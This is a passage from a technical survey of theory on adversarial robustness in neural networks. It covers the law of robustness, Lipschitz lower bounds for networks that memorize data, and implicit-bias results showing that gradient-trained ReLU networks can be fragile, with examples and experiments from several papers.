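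With finite data, even an unpenalized fit can leave much of the initial function $f_0$ in place, as in the earlier case of 100 examples in 1,000 dimensions. The quadratic task gives a rough idea of how much data is needed to remove it. For $d = 450$, a quadratic form has about 101,000 free coefficients, so the million examples in the experiments were enough to cancel $f_0$ completely. At widths of $d$ or more, a few thousand examples would have left most of it in place.

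## How smooth a finite network that memorizes its data can be

The gradients calculated so far are for the function that a particular training procedure finds. Other weights in a network of the same size might fit the same labels more smoothly. Several theorems limit how smooth the network can be, as measured by its Lipschitz constant, for any weights that fit the labels. Inputs here have norm 1 or close to it.

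### A conjecture about two-layer networks

By Conjecture 1 of Bubeck and colleagues, every two-layer network with $k$ neurons that fits coin-toss labels at $n$ random inputs on the unit sphere should, with high probability, satisfy

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge c\,\sqrt{n/k}$$

for some constant $c > 0$, whatever its weights and its (Lipschitz) activation. Fitting the labels at all takes about $n/d$ neurons, since each neuron has about $d$ weights, and at that size the conjectured minimum is of order $\sqrt{d}$. A bounded Lipschitz constant takes about $n$ neurons, one per example. Smooth fitting would therefore cost $d$ times as many neurons as fitting alone.

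When $n$ is of order $d$, the conjecture has a short proof. The output depends on the input $x$ only through the $k$ numbers $w_j^\top x$, which are determined by the projection of $x$ onto a $k$-dimensional space. Two inputs with opposite labels lie about $\sqrt{2}$ apart, but their projections are typically only about $\sqrt{2k/d}$ apart. The output has to change by 2 over that shorter distance, which requires a slope of order $\sqrt{d/k}$. The weights may depend on the data, but with at least $d$ examples no choice of $k$ directions keeps the projections of most pairs much further apart. For $n$ much larger than $d$, this bound is weaker than the conjectured one because it doesn't grow with $n$.

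For the activation $t^2$ and $k \le d$, Bubeck and colleagues prove a stronger lower bound of order $\sqrt{nd}/k$. At $k = d$ this is $\sqrt{n/d}$, and adding neurons doesn't lower it because $d$ neurons can already produce every quadratic form. So a lower bound of order $\sqrt{n/d}$ applies to every quadratic network, however it is trained, as it does to lazily trained $t^2$ models.

Their experiments agree with the conjecture. They trained ReLU networks on between 100 and 2,000 random labels and recorded the largest gradient at 1,000 new random inputs. This gradient grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{n/k}$. With 10,000 examples and $d$ between 10 and 5,000, the largest gradient stayed roughly constant for $k = n$ and grew like $\sqrt{d}$ for $k = 10n/d$. Gradients at random inputs can only underestimate the Lipschitz constant, sometimes badly. For their network of caps in high dimension,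 this measurement would be zero.

### The universal law

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower bound that covers networks of any fixed depth and most other parametrized models. It has three conditions:

- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that $\Pr\big(|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f| \ge t\big) \le 2\exp\big(-dt^2/(2cL^2)\big)$ for every bounded function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$. Gaussian inputs and uniform inputs on a sphere or cube qualify. So do mixtures of such distributions, if they have far fewer components than there are examples.
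- The labels lie between $-1$ and $1$ and contain noise of variance $\zeta^2 > 0$.
- The model has $p$ parameters, whose size is at most polynomial in $n$ and $d$, and a small change in the parameters changes the output only slightly at every input.

With high probability, every model in the class with training error $\varepsilon < \zeta^2$ then satisfies

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\zeta^2 - \varepsilon}{\zeta}\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

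up to logarithmic factors. A two-layer network has $p \approx kd$, so this proves Conjecture 1 up to logarithms for weights of polynomial size.

The proof starts from the training error. Writing $y_i = g(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$ and expanding the square gives

$$\frac1n\sum_i (f(x_i) - y_i)^2 = \frac1n\sum_i (f(x_i)-g(x_i))^2 - \frac2n\sum_i \varepsilon_i\,(f(x_i) - g(x_i)) + \frac1n\sum_i \varepsilon_i^2.$$

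The last term is close to $\zeta^2$, the average of $\varepsilon_i\,g(x_i)$ is close to zero, and the first term on the right is never negative. A training error of $\varepsilon$ is therefore possible only if $f$ correlates with the noise:

$$\frac1n\sum_i \varepsilon_i f(x_i) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\zeta^2-\varepsilon}{2}.$$

A smooth function rarely does this by chance. Fix one $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ before drawing the data. By isoperimetry, $f(x_i)$ differs from its mean by only about $L/\sqrt{d}$, and the mean itself contributes almost nothing because the noise averages out. The correlation is then an average of $n$ independent terms of size $\zeta L/\sqrt{d}$, with a standard deviation of about $\zeta L/\sqrt{nd}$. The required value is

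$$\frac{(\zeta^2 - \varepsilon)\sqrt{nd}}{2\,\zeta L}$$

standard deviations away from zero.

Training can pick the best function in the class, but the best of $N$ candidates reaches only about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations by chance. A class with $p$ parameters contains infinitely many functions, but a fine grid in parameter space approximates all of them closely enough. The number of grid points $N$ is exponential in $p$, so $\log N$ is $p$ times a logarithm. Setting the two numbers of standard deviations equal and solving for $L$ gives the law.

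Because only the number of candidates matters, training a large network and pruning it to $s$ nonzero weights does not avoid Bubeck and Sellke's bound. The bound still holds with $s$ in place of $p$, up to a logarithmic factor in the original size.

No such universal law holds for gradient energy. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit every label and still have an exponentially small average squared gradient. Dohmatob can prove lower bounds on gradient energy only because RF and NTK models can't represent such functions, or because the fits he considers can't produce them.

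### Ten thousand coin tosses

Take $n = 10{,}000$ coin-toss labels in $d = 1{,}000$ dimensions. Without constants and logarithms, the law gives these minimum Lipschitz constants for exact fitting with a two-layer network:

| Neurons | Parameters | $\sqrt{nd/p}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 32 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 1 |

With 100 neurons, the Lipschitz constant can guarantee the sign of the output only within a distance of about 0.1 of a training input.

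The constant in front of the bound is small, however. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) states the law with explicit constants, and for exactly fitted coin tosses the factor is 1/512. That reduces the 10 in the table to 0.02, even before the logarithm is included. Any function that takes the values $+1$ and $-1$ at inputs $\sqrt{2}$ apart has a Lipschitz constant of at least $\sqrt{2}$. Even at $p = n$, roughly the fewest parameters that can fit the data, the explicit bound exceeds $\sqrt{2}$ only above about two million dimensions. The theorem shows how the minimum Lipschitz constant scales with $n$, $d$ and $p$, but it doesn't give a useful numerical bound for a network of ordinary size.

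Bubeck and Sellke compare their law's prediction, about $nd$ parameters, with experiments on MNIST, and call the comparison "highly speculative". In experiments by Aleksander Madry and coauthors, networks trained against attacks went from about 10% to 90% robust accuracy at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at 3 million. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, $nd$ is 47 million. Handwritten digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, and replacing $d$ with an effective dimension between 15 and 150 lowers the prediction to between 1 and 10 million. This range is closer to the experiments than the 60,000 parameters needed to fit the labels, but it depends on a dimension that nobody knows how to measure for this purpose. The experiments also concern attacks that slightly change each pixel of a test image, whereas the law relates training error to the Euclidean Lipschitz constant.

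General models can achieve the law's rate, though the functions Bubeck and Sellke use to show this are not two-layer networks. They place a bump of height $y_i$ around every training input. The resulting function takes about $nd$ numbers to specify and has a bounded Lipschitz constant. To use fewer parameters, they first project the inputs onto $p/n$ dimensions. This multiplies the distances between inputs by about $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$, so the bumps must be steeper by a factor of about $\sqrt{nd/p}$, which matches the law.

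### Weights of any size

In general, the law requires some limit on the size of the parameters. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter $a$ that has a Lipschitz constant of order $d^{3/2}$ and can match at least three quarters of the labels for up to $2^d/100$ examples. With $p = 1$, the law would require a Lipschitz constant of order $\sqrt{nd}$, which is exponentially large in $d$ at the largest sample sizes. The coordinate planes cut the sphere into $2^d$ pieces, and most examples fall into pieces of their own. Each whole-number value of $a$ encodes a table of labels for the pieces, and covering every possible table requires values up to $2^{2^d}$, a number with 309 digits for $d = 10$.

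Conjecture 1 puts no limit on the weights, and two-layer networks turn out not to allow this trick, at least with piecewise-linear activations. Shmalo proved in July 2026 that, with high probability, every such network that fits $n$ coin-toss labels has

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\ge\; c\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{k\,\log(C k n d)}},$$

where $c$ and $C$ depend only on the number of linear pieces in the activation. The theorem covers the ReLU, holds for uniform inputs on the sphere with $d \ge 3$ and for Gaussian inputs (if $d$ is larger than a multiple of $\log n$), and needs only a training error of at most 1/2.

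A grid over the parameters can't prove this. Without a bound on the weights the grid is infinite, and requiring the function to be smooth doesn't bound them. Two neurons with identical hidden weights and output weights of a million and minus a million compute the zero function together. Shmalo therefore counts functions instead of parameter settings. Any ReLU network can be rewritten as

$$f(x) = q^\top x + b + \sum_j \alpha_j \max(u_j^\top x - t_j,\, 0), \qquad \lVert u_j\rVert = 1,$$

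with at most $k$ terms in the sum and a different hyperplane $u_j^\top x = t_j$ for each. Neurons that share a hyperplane merge into one term, and the million and minus a million disappear.

The rigidity lemma then bounds the remaining coefficients. Walk in a straight line across hyperplane $j$, at a point that lies on none of the others. Only neuron $j$ switches there, so the slope of $f$ along the line jumps by exactly $\alpha_j$. If $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, the slope lies between $-L$ and $L$ on both sides, and hence

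$$|\alpha_j| \le 2L.$$

Two terms with nearly parallel hyperplanes and coefficients of $10{,}000$ and $-10{,}000$ can almost cancel at most inputs. They don't cancel in the thin gap between the hyperplanes, where the slope is about 10,000. On the sphere, the path crosses the hyperplane at an angle, so the bound becomes $|\alpha_j|\sqrt{1-t_j^2} \le 2L$.

Bounds on $q$ and $b$ follow from those on the $\alpha_j$. Every network with Lipschitz constant at most $L$ can now be described by about $kd$ bounded numbers, so a finite grid suffices, and the rest of the proof is Bubeck and Sellke's argument. The bound depends on the number of distinct hyperplanes where the function has a kink, so adding redundant neurons doesn't relax it. On the circle ($d = 2$), the lemma fails because a hyperplane meets the circle in just two points, where the kinks of several neurons can coincide and cancel.

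Smooth activations have no kinks, and the lemma has no direct equivalent for them. The difference quotient

$$\frac{\sigma(u^\top x + \eta) - \sigma(u^\top x)}{\eta}$$

can stay bounded and smooth as $\eta \to 0$, while its two output weights $\pm 1/\eta$ grow without limit. The universal law still covers smooth activations with weights of polynomial size, so the open case is that of enormous weights. For a single neuron with any Lipschitz activation, Shmalo proves the full rate $\sqrt{n}$ without a logarithm, provided $n$ exceeds a multiple of $d\log n$. He has similar results for two and three neurons, but for most larger widths the question is open. Whether the logarithm is needed for the ReLU is open as well.

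### Enough parameters do not make a model smooth

All these theorems are lower bounds. They show that no network below a certain size can memorize the data smoothly, but a larger network can still be steep.

Smooth networks of the right size do exist. Shmalo fits $n$ arbitrary labels between $-1$ and $1$ with the $2n$-neuron ReLU network

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\rho(x_i^\top x), \qquad \rho(u) = 4\big[\max(u - \tfrac34, 0) - \max(u - 1, 0)\big].$$

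The function $\rho$ is zero up to $u = 3/4$ and rises to 1 at $u = 1$. If all inner products between different training inputs have absolute value at most 1/8, no two bumps overlap, and the slope along the sphere is at most $4\sqrt{1 - 9/16} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.6$. The Lipschitz constant in straight-line distance is then at most $\tfrac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{7} \approx 4.2$, within a factor of about three of the lower bound $\sqrt{2}$. Random inputs satisfy the inner-product condition with probability at least $1 - 1/n$ once $d$ exceeds a constant multiple of $\log n$.

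This is Bubeck and colleagues' network of caps, but with each cap made wider. The term $\max(u-1, 0)$ is zero everywhere on the sphere, so $n$ neurons would be enough there. The other $n$ only stop the bumps from rising further outside the sphere.

Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find such a smooth network. An RF model with a ReLU or tanh activation remains sensitive at every width, even with far more than $nd$ parameters, where the universal law no longer excludes a smooth fit. NTK models with an even activation and a zero start reach the law's rate at new inputs, for widths between about $n$ and $d$.

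Networks that learn their features may also stay well above the bound. Shmalo trained ReLU networks on 192 coin-toss labels in 24 dimensions until the training error was below 1/2, with a penalty on an upper bound for the Lipschitz constant:

| Neurons | Largest slope found | $\sqrt{n/k}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| 96 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| 384 | 4.8 | 0.7 |

Using sixteen times as many neurons reduced the slope by only 14%. Shmalo notes that the penalty is a stand-in and that the training did not reach the true minimum, so smoother fits may exist. The construction with $2n$ neurons does not apply here because random inputs in 24 dimensions are too far from perpendicular.

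### Other inputs, classifiers and robust test error

The factor $d$ in the universal law comes from isoperimetry, and bounds that assume less about the inputs can lose part or all of it. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) allows any distribution on a bounded set. As Peter summarizes its results, the Lipschitz constant is at least of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ for parameters of polynomial size, and at least of order $n^{1/d}$ for any model. The first bound drops below a constant once there are more parameters than examples. The second reflects how close together $n$ points in $d$ dimensions must be, and $n^{1/d}$ is only 1.01 for 10,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions.

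Peter's own theorem covers log-concave inputs, whose density has a concave logarithm. These include products of Laplace distributions, which isoperimetry excludes because their large deviations are too common. Let $Q$ be $p$ times the usual logarithm, plus a small term for the failure probability. If $Q \le 61n$ and no direction has variance above order $1/d$, the law holds at the rate $\sqrt{nd/Q}$, up to a factor of $\sqrt{\log d}$. A 2026 proof of the KLS conjecture, which concerns how strongly log-concave distributions concentrate, removes that factor.

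The condition $Q \le 61n$ excludes the models with $nd$ parameters that made the law interesting. For larger $Q$, Peter's bound weakens to order $n\sqrt{d}/Q$, a rate Bubeck and Sellke had already noted under a similar assumption. Under this weaker bound, a bounded Lipschitz constant requires only about $n\sqrt{d}$ parameters instead of $nd$, again without logarithms. For $Q$ above $2^{28}n$, Peter constructs a case with Laplace inputs where the weaker bound has the right order, so the weakening is not only a flaw in the proof.

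In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) measure a classifier's robustness by its class stability, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. The Lipschitz constant is unsuitable because a classifier's output jumps from one label to another. Let $p \ge n$ be the logarithm of the number of classifiers in a finite set. Under isoperimetry and mild conditions on the shape of the decision regions, any classifier in the set whose training error is clearly below the best achievable test error has class stability of at most order $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$. Stability of order 1 therefore requires $p$ to be at least of order $nd$. For infinite families, they prove the same rate for the average size of the score divided by the score's Lipschitz constant.

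On data from a single isoperimetric distribution, though, only a classifier that gives nearly all inputs the same label can have a stability well above $1/\sqrt{d}$, because the signed distance to the boundary has Lipschitz constant 1 and is therefore almost constant. Von Berg and colleagues say the result extends to clustered data, where it is more informative. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, stability rose with width among networks that classified at least 99% of the training data correctly.

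Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robust test error, the error on new inputs after an attack. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, derive a simple link. If a model has training error $\varepsilon$ and Lipschitz constant $L$, an attack of length $r$ can raise its training error to at most $(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + Lr)^2$. Its error on new data is at least $\zeta^2$ with or without an attack, so

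$$\text{robust test error} - \text{robust training error} \;\ge\; \zeta^2 - \big(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + Lr\big)^2.$$

When a model exactly fits coin-toss labels with $L = 5$ and $r = 0.1$, the gap is at least 0.75. More and colleagues use this gap to recover the bound of order $n^{1/d}$, and find that the bound depends on the perturbation radius when they consider only functions with a small robust loss. The guaranteed gap is larger for smoother models, because smoothness limits how much perturbing the training inputs worsens the fit but cannot bring the error on new data below the noise level.

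## Whether gradient descent finds robust networks when features are learned

When the inputs are nearly perpendicular, a two-layer network with one or two neurons per example can fit any labels smoothly if its hidden weights point at individual examples. Rich training can turn the hidden weights that far, unlike lazy training. For ReLU networks, however, several theorems show that rich training produces fragile networks even when every label is correct, typically because the hidden weights end up pointing at whole classes. With more detailed labels or a different activation, rich training can find a robust network.

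### Margins in parameter space

These results concern classification with labels $+1$ and $-1$. The loss on each example is the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-y f(x)})$ or the exponential loss $e^{-y f(x)}$, and every neuron has a trainable bias:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j \max(w_j^\top x + b_j,\, 0).$$

Both losses keep falling as the outputs grow, so the parameter vector $\theta$ grows without limit and only its direction converges. The direction alone determines every prediction, because multiplying $\theta$ by a positive number does not change the sign of the output.

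Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, worked out which directions are possible under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the training loss is small enough that every example is on the correct side, $\theta$ converges in direction to a point that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions, called the KKT conditions, of the problem

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f(x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i.$$

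The conditions require multipliers $\lambda_i \ge 0$, equal to zero unless $y_i f(x_i) = 1$, such that

$$w_j = v_j \sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_i\, y_i\, s_{ij}\, x_i, \qquad b_j = v_j \sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_i\, y_i\, s_{ij},$$

and a similar equation for $v_j$. Here $s_{ij}$ is 1 if neuron $j$ is active at $x_i$, 0 if it is inactive, and anything in between if $x_i$ lies exactly at the neuron's threshold. Each hidden weight vector is therefore a weighted sum of training inputs. A point can satisfy these conditions without being the best solution of the problem.

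For a linear classifier without a bias, the shortest weight vector satisfying $y_i f(x_i) \ge 1$ also gives the decision boundary furthest from the data. For a network, the corresponding problem minimizes the length of the whole parameter vector, but a network with small parameters can still have a boundary very close to the data.

### One hundred perpendicular inputs

In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) illustrate this conflict with perpendicular inputs. One example has 100 such inputs in 1,000 dimensions, each with norm $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$, half labeled $+1$ and half $-1$. Each of the three networks below outputs exactly the right label at every input. The values in the second column are calculated with each neuron's hidden and output weights scaled to minimize $\lVert\theta\rVert$.

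| Network | $\tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ | Smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary from a training input, relative to the input's norm |
|---|---|---|
| $\sum_i y_i \max(2x_i^\top x/d - 1,\, 0)$ | 100 | 50% |
| $\sum_i y_i \max(x_i^\top x/d,\, 0)$ | 3.2 | 14% |
| One neuron per class, satisfying the KKT conditions | 0.44 | 10% |

In the network with biases of $-1$, only neuron $i$ is active near $x_i$, and switching that neuron off or another one on takes a perturbation half as long as the input. Almost all of this network's parameter norm comes from the biases. Without them the parameters are much smaller, but every input lies at the threshold of the 99 other neurons. A short perturbation can then activate all 50 neurons of the opposite class.

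In the network with one neuron per class, the hidden weights are proportional to $P - sN$ and $N - sP$, where $P$ and $N$ are the sums of the positive and negative inputs and $s = n/(2d+n) \approx 0.05$. Small positive biases put each input exactly at the threshold of the opposite class's neuron. Wherever both neurons are active, the network computes

$$f(x) = \frac1d \sum_{i=1}^n y_i\, x_i^\top x,$$

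which is the minimum-norm linear interpolator of the same data.

Let $z = \frac1n\sum_i y_i x_i$. Subtracting $z$ from any positive input lowers the positive neuron's contribution from 1 to $1/2$ and the negative neuron's from 0 to $-1/2$, so the output falls from 1 to 0. Similarly, adding $z$ to any negative input raises the output from $-1$ to 0. The length of $z$ is $\sqrt{d/n} \approx 3.2$, or 10% of an input's norm, and slightly longer steps in these directions flip all 100 predictions. At the training inputs, this network is exactly as easy to attack as a linear model, although it was free to learn its features.

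### Nearly perpendicular inputs with arbitrary labels

Vardi and colleagues prove that every KKT point has this weakness when the inputs have norm $\sqrt{d}$ and are nearly perpendicular. Let $\tau$ be the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs. The theorem requires

$$n \le \frac{d+1}{3(\tau + 1)}$$

and at least a fixed fraction of the examples in each class. Then some multiple $z$ of $\sum_i y_i x_i$, with length of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, flips the prediction at every training input, subtracted from the positive ones and added to the negative ones. Robust networks exist for the same data. If $\tau \le cd$ with $c < 1$, a network with one neuron per example withstands every perturbation up to length $(1-c)\sqrt{d}/4$.

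The proof follows the example, first using the KKT conditions to show that every training example has $y_i f(x_i) = 1$ exactly. Because each hidden weight vector is a signed sum of nearly perpendicular inputs, moving a positive input by $-z$ lowers the input to every neuron with a positive output weight and raises it for every neuron with a negative one. Some of the latter may start below their thresholds, and the first part of the step only brings these up to zero. The rest of the step lowers the output from 1 to $-1$ or below.

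The result does not depend on the number of neurons or the initial weights, and $z$ depends only on the training data. The same perturbation therefore works on many inputs and on every two-layer ReLU network that gradient flow might reach from these data. Experiments have found both properties, called universality and transferability, in trained networks.

For uniformly random inputs, the condition on $n$ allows only about $\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples. With 100 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions, $\tau$ is around 120, and the condition would allow no more than two or three examples. The experiments suggest that the effect holds well beyond this limit. Vardi and colleagues trained networks of 1,000 neurons on random binary labels, with $d$ between 100 and 1,000 and up to $d^{1.5}$ examples, which is about 32,000 at the largest dimension. At least 92% of the examples ended up on the margin (allowing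 10% slack), and a single perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$ flipped the predictions for all of these.

They also varied the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons with $n = d$, and the length of the perturbation barely changed. At 8,000 neurons and 1,000 examples, the law of robustness no longer rules out a smooth fit, so the non-robustness comes from the solution that training selects.

### Clusters and new test inputs

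The theorem of Vardi and colleagues concerns attacks on the training inputs. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extend it to new inputs and much larger datasets by assuming that the data form clusters. There are $J$ clusters with means $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_J$ of norm $\sqrt{d}$. An input is one of these means plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma \le 1$ in every coordinate, and all inputs in a cluster have the same label. The means must be nearly perpendicular:

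$$J\Big(\max_{i\neq j}|\mu_i^\top\mu_j| + 4\sigma\sqrt{d}\ln d + 1\Big) \le \frac{d - 4\sigma\sqrt{d}\ln d + 1}{10}.$$

The training set needs at least $J\ln^2 d$ examples, roughly enough to include every cluster, and may be larger than any fixed power of $d$.

With high probability, every KKT point then classifies almost all new inputs correctly, however many neurons the network has. But shifting the inputs by a multiple of $\sum_j y_j\mu_j$ (with $y_j$ the label of cluster $j$) flips almost all of these predictions, provided each label belongs to a fixed fraction of the clusters. The shift only needs length of order $\sqrt{d/J}$. A network with one neuron per cluster, hidden weights $4\mu_j/d$ and biases of $-2$ is just as accurate and withstands perturbations of length up to $\sqrt{d}/8$. If the clusters are very tight, even copying the label of the nearest training example is robust to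 perturbations of order $\sqrt{d}$.

Frei and colleagues explain the difference in terms of the gradient. Near a given input, only one neuron of the robust network is active, so the output responds to a single cluster direction. The linear classifier with weights $\frac1d\sum_j y_j\mu_j$ responds to all $J$ directions, which makes its gradient about $\sqrt{J}$ times as long as a single cluster's contribution. The trained ReLU network also responds to all the directions, although it is not linear.

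The size of the perturbation depends on the number of clusters, $J$. For the linear classifier it is about $1/\sqrt{J}$ of a mean's norm. With ten clusters that is 32%, which would be plainly visible in an image, and it falls to 3% only with about 1,000 clusters. The proof also requires very high dimensions. With ten perpendicular means and $\sigma = 1$, its condition holds only above about 50 million dimensions, though about 3,400 are enough when $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{d}$.

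The labels here contain no noise, so this fragility has a different cause from the one in Dohmatob's theorems. Frei and colleagues noted that, for nonlinear networks that interpolate noisy labels, every useful guarantee on test error then known required fewer examples than dimensions.

### Averaged features and more detailed labels

The KKT conditions constrain the limit of training but don't determine which network it is. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) identify the network for exactly perpendicular means, $\sigma = 1$ and very small initial weights. They fix the output weights, half positive and half negative, and train the rest by ordinary gradient descent. After a finite number of steps, the weight vector of every positive hidden neuron is close to a multiple of the sum of the positive cluster means, and that of every negative neuron is close to the same multiple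 of the sum of the negative cluster means. Perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/J}$ then reduce the network's accuracy to nearly zero.

The proof requires a dimension of at least order $J^{10}$ and at least order $J^7$ examples. For $J = 10$ clusters, the required dimension is ten billion, ignoring constants. In an experiment with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 examples, the hidden weights nevertheless aligned about equally with all the clusters of their class.

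Li and colleagues then give the network more information by labeling each training example with its cluster instead of its class. The network has one group of neurons and one output per cluster. A softmax turns the outputs into probabilities, and the classifier predicts the positive class if the probabilities of the positive clusters sum to more than those of the negative clusters. Gradient descent now aligns each neuron with a single cluster mean, and the classifier withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt{d}$, the best possible rate.

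Detailed labels alone do not guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues construct another network that predicts every cluster correctly, but each of its neurons still contains the sum of all the means in its class. This network is as fragile as the binary classifier. On the cluster task, gradient descent's bias toward particular solutions makes the trained network robust.

For their robustness experiments, Li and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five and divided the MNIST digits into odd and even. ResNet-18 networks trained on all ten labels had higher accuracy under attack than those trained on two, as did two-layer networks on the synthetic clusters. To get a binary prediction from the ten-label networks, they summed each group's raw outputs instead of its probabilities. On ten noiseless perpendicular clusters, this loses much of the robustness gained from learning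 separate features. Averaged features fail under a perturbation of 32% of the input's norm, and separate features with summed ReLU outputs fail at 41%. With summed softmax probabilities and large outputs, separate features would withstand perturbations of up to 71%.

### An activation that separates the clusters

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, keep the binary labels and change the activation. Each neuron contributes

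$$v_j\,\frac{\max(w_j^\top x,\, 0)^p}{\lVert w_j\rVert^{p-1}},$$

which is an ordinary ReLU neuron for $p = 1$. They call the version with larger $p$ a polynomial ReLU. The cluster centres are perpendicular and have length 1.

The power $p$ determines whether an attack gets stronger when it is spread over many clusters. Suppose there is one neuron per cluster and an attacker perturbs an input at the centre of a positive cluster. Spreading a perturbation of length $r$ evenly over $q$ negative clusters moves the input by $r/\sqrt{q}$ towards each of them. With $p = 1$, the $q$ neurons together contribute $q \cdot r/\sqrt{q} = r\sqrt{q}$, which grows with the number of clusters. With $p = 2$, they contribute $q \cdot r^2/q = r^2$, which doesn't depend on $q$. Min and Vidal prove that for $p \ge 2$ this network withstands perturbations of length up to about $\sqrt{2}/2 \approx 0.71$, half the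 distance between two centres. A ReLU network with averaged features fails at about $1/\sqrt{J}$.

The power $p$ also affects which features the network learns. When the initial weights are very small, neurons change direction before they grow. At first, a positive neuron turns towards a signed sum of the training inputs that activate it, each weighted in proportion to the $(p-1)$-th power of the cosine of its angle to the neuron. For $p = 1$, all active inputs count equally, and the neuron turns towards the class average. For $p = 3$, the inputs closest to the neuron dominate, and it turns towards a single cluster. A very large $p$ would make almost every neuron's output and gradient vanish.

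In 2024 Min and Vidal proved only part of this, for a training set made up of the exact cluster centres, and conjectured where training ends. Li and colleagues' theorem confirms the ReLU half of the conjecture in a slightly different setting. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proves that, for the polynomial ReLU, gradient flow reaches a classifier that withstands the largest Euclidean attack any accurate classifier can, without training on adversarial examples.

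The 2024 paper also tests the activation on real images. Networks of 500 neurons that classified MNIST digits as odd or even became more robust as $p$ increased, and slightly more accurate on clean images. The same happened with networks of 2,000 neurons on Caltech256, a set of photographs. Min and Vidal had grouped these photographs into ten artificial classes and passed them through a pretrained network. On MNIST the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the mechanism in the proof does not fully explain the gain. Min and Vidal suspect the gain comes from more varied hidden features, because the matrix of hidden outputs had a higher effective rank.

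### How long the limit takes

Even when gradient descent converges to a robust network, it may take far too long to get there. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies a network of two ReLU neurons trained on two points, $x = -1$ with label $-1$ and $x = 1$ with label $+1$. The most robust decision boundary is at 0, and gradient descent converges to it from any start that already classifies both points with a small enough loss.

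The boundary lies at $(b_2 - b_1)/(w_1 - w_2)$. Over $t$ training steps, the denominator grows like $\ln t$, while the numerator tends to a constant that depends on the initial weights and is almost never zero. The distance to the best boundary therefore shrinks like $1/\ln t$. Halving this distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

Slow convergence also makes the theorems about KKT points less applicable to ordinary training, because they describe the same kind of limit. Vardi and colleagues increased their learning rate by 10% every 100 iterations and stopped only when the loss was below $10^{-30}$. Li and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem because it applies after a finite number of steps.

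The choice of optimizer may also matter. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) proves that on one arrangement of Gaussian clusters, gradient descent trains a two-layer ReLU network to a linear predictor with a suboptimal margin. Adam, a widely used optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter, learns a nonlinear predictor closer to the best possible one. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the result on convergence to KKT points to cover Adam and a newer optimizer, Muon, and *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends it to a wider class of networks. The proofs of fragility don't automatically apply in these settings, because they rely on the KKT conditions for two-layer ReLU networks and the Euclidean parameter norm.

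### Small initial weights and average stability

*Robustness in deep learning*, which bounds the average stability of lazily trained networks, also has a theorem for two-layer ReLU networks outside the lazy regime. Both layers start with weights of standard deviation about $k^{-c}$ with $c \ge 1.5$, the width $k$ is much larger than $n^2$, and gradient descent minimizes the squared loss for a limited time. With high probability, the average stability, divided by the radius of the perturbation, is then at most of order

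$$\frac{\sqrt{n\log k} + n}{k^{c-1}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n^3k}} + \frac{1}{k^{c-1/2}}\right).$$

For $c = 2$, the paper simplifies the bound to order $(\sqrt{n\log k}+n)/k^{2.5}$, but this drops the larger of the two terms in the parentheses. The correct order is $1/(\sqrt{n}\,k^{1.5})$, as long as $\log k$ is no larger than $n$, so the bound still falls as the width grows, but more slowly than the paper's simplification implies.

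The more serious limitation is that the theorem covers only the early stage of training, when the network's outputs are still close to zero. A ReLU network without biases satisfies $f(x) = \nabla f(x)^\top x$, so for unit-norm inputs the magnitude of its output is at most the norm of its gradient. With 100 examples, a million neurons and $c = 2$, the bound is about $10^{-10}$. On MNIST-sized inputs, typical outputs are then at most a few billionths, ignoring constants, while the labels are of order 1. The bound is therefore of little use for a network that has fitted its data, and it applies only to random perturbations.

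Robustness early in training may not last. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) compares the internal features of clean and corrupted images during standard training. In the early layers, the two sets of features became less similar as training went on, especially for severe corruptions. The corruptions were not adversarial attacks.

### Experiments that change the regime

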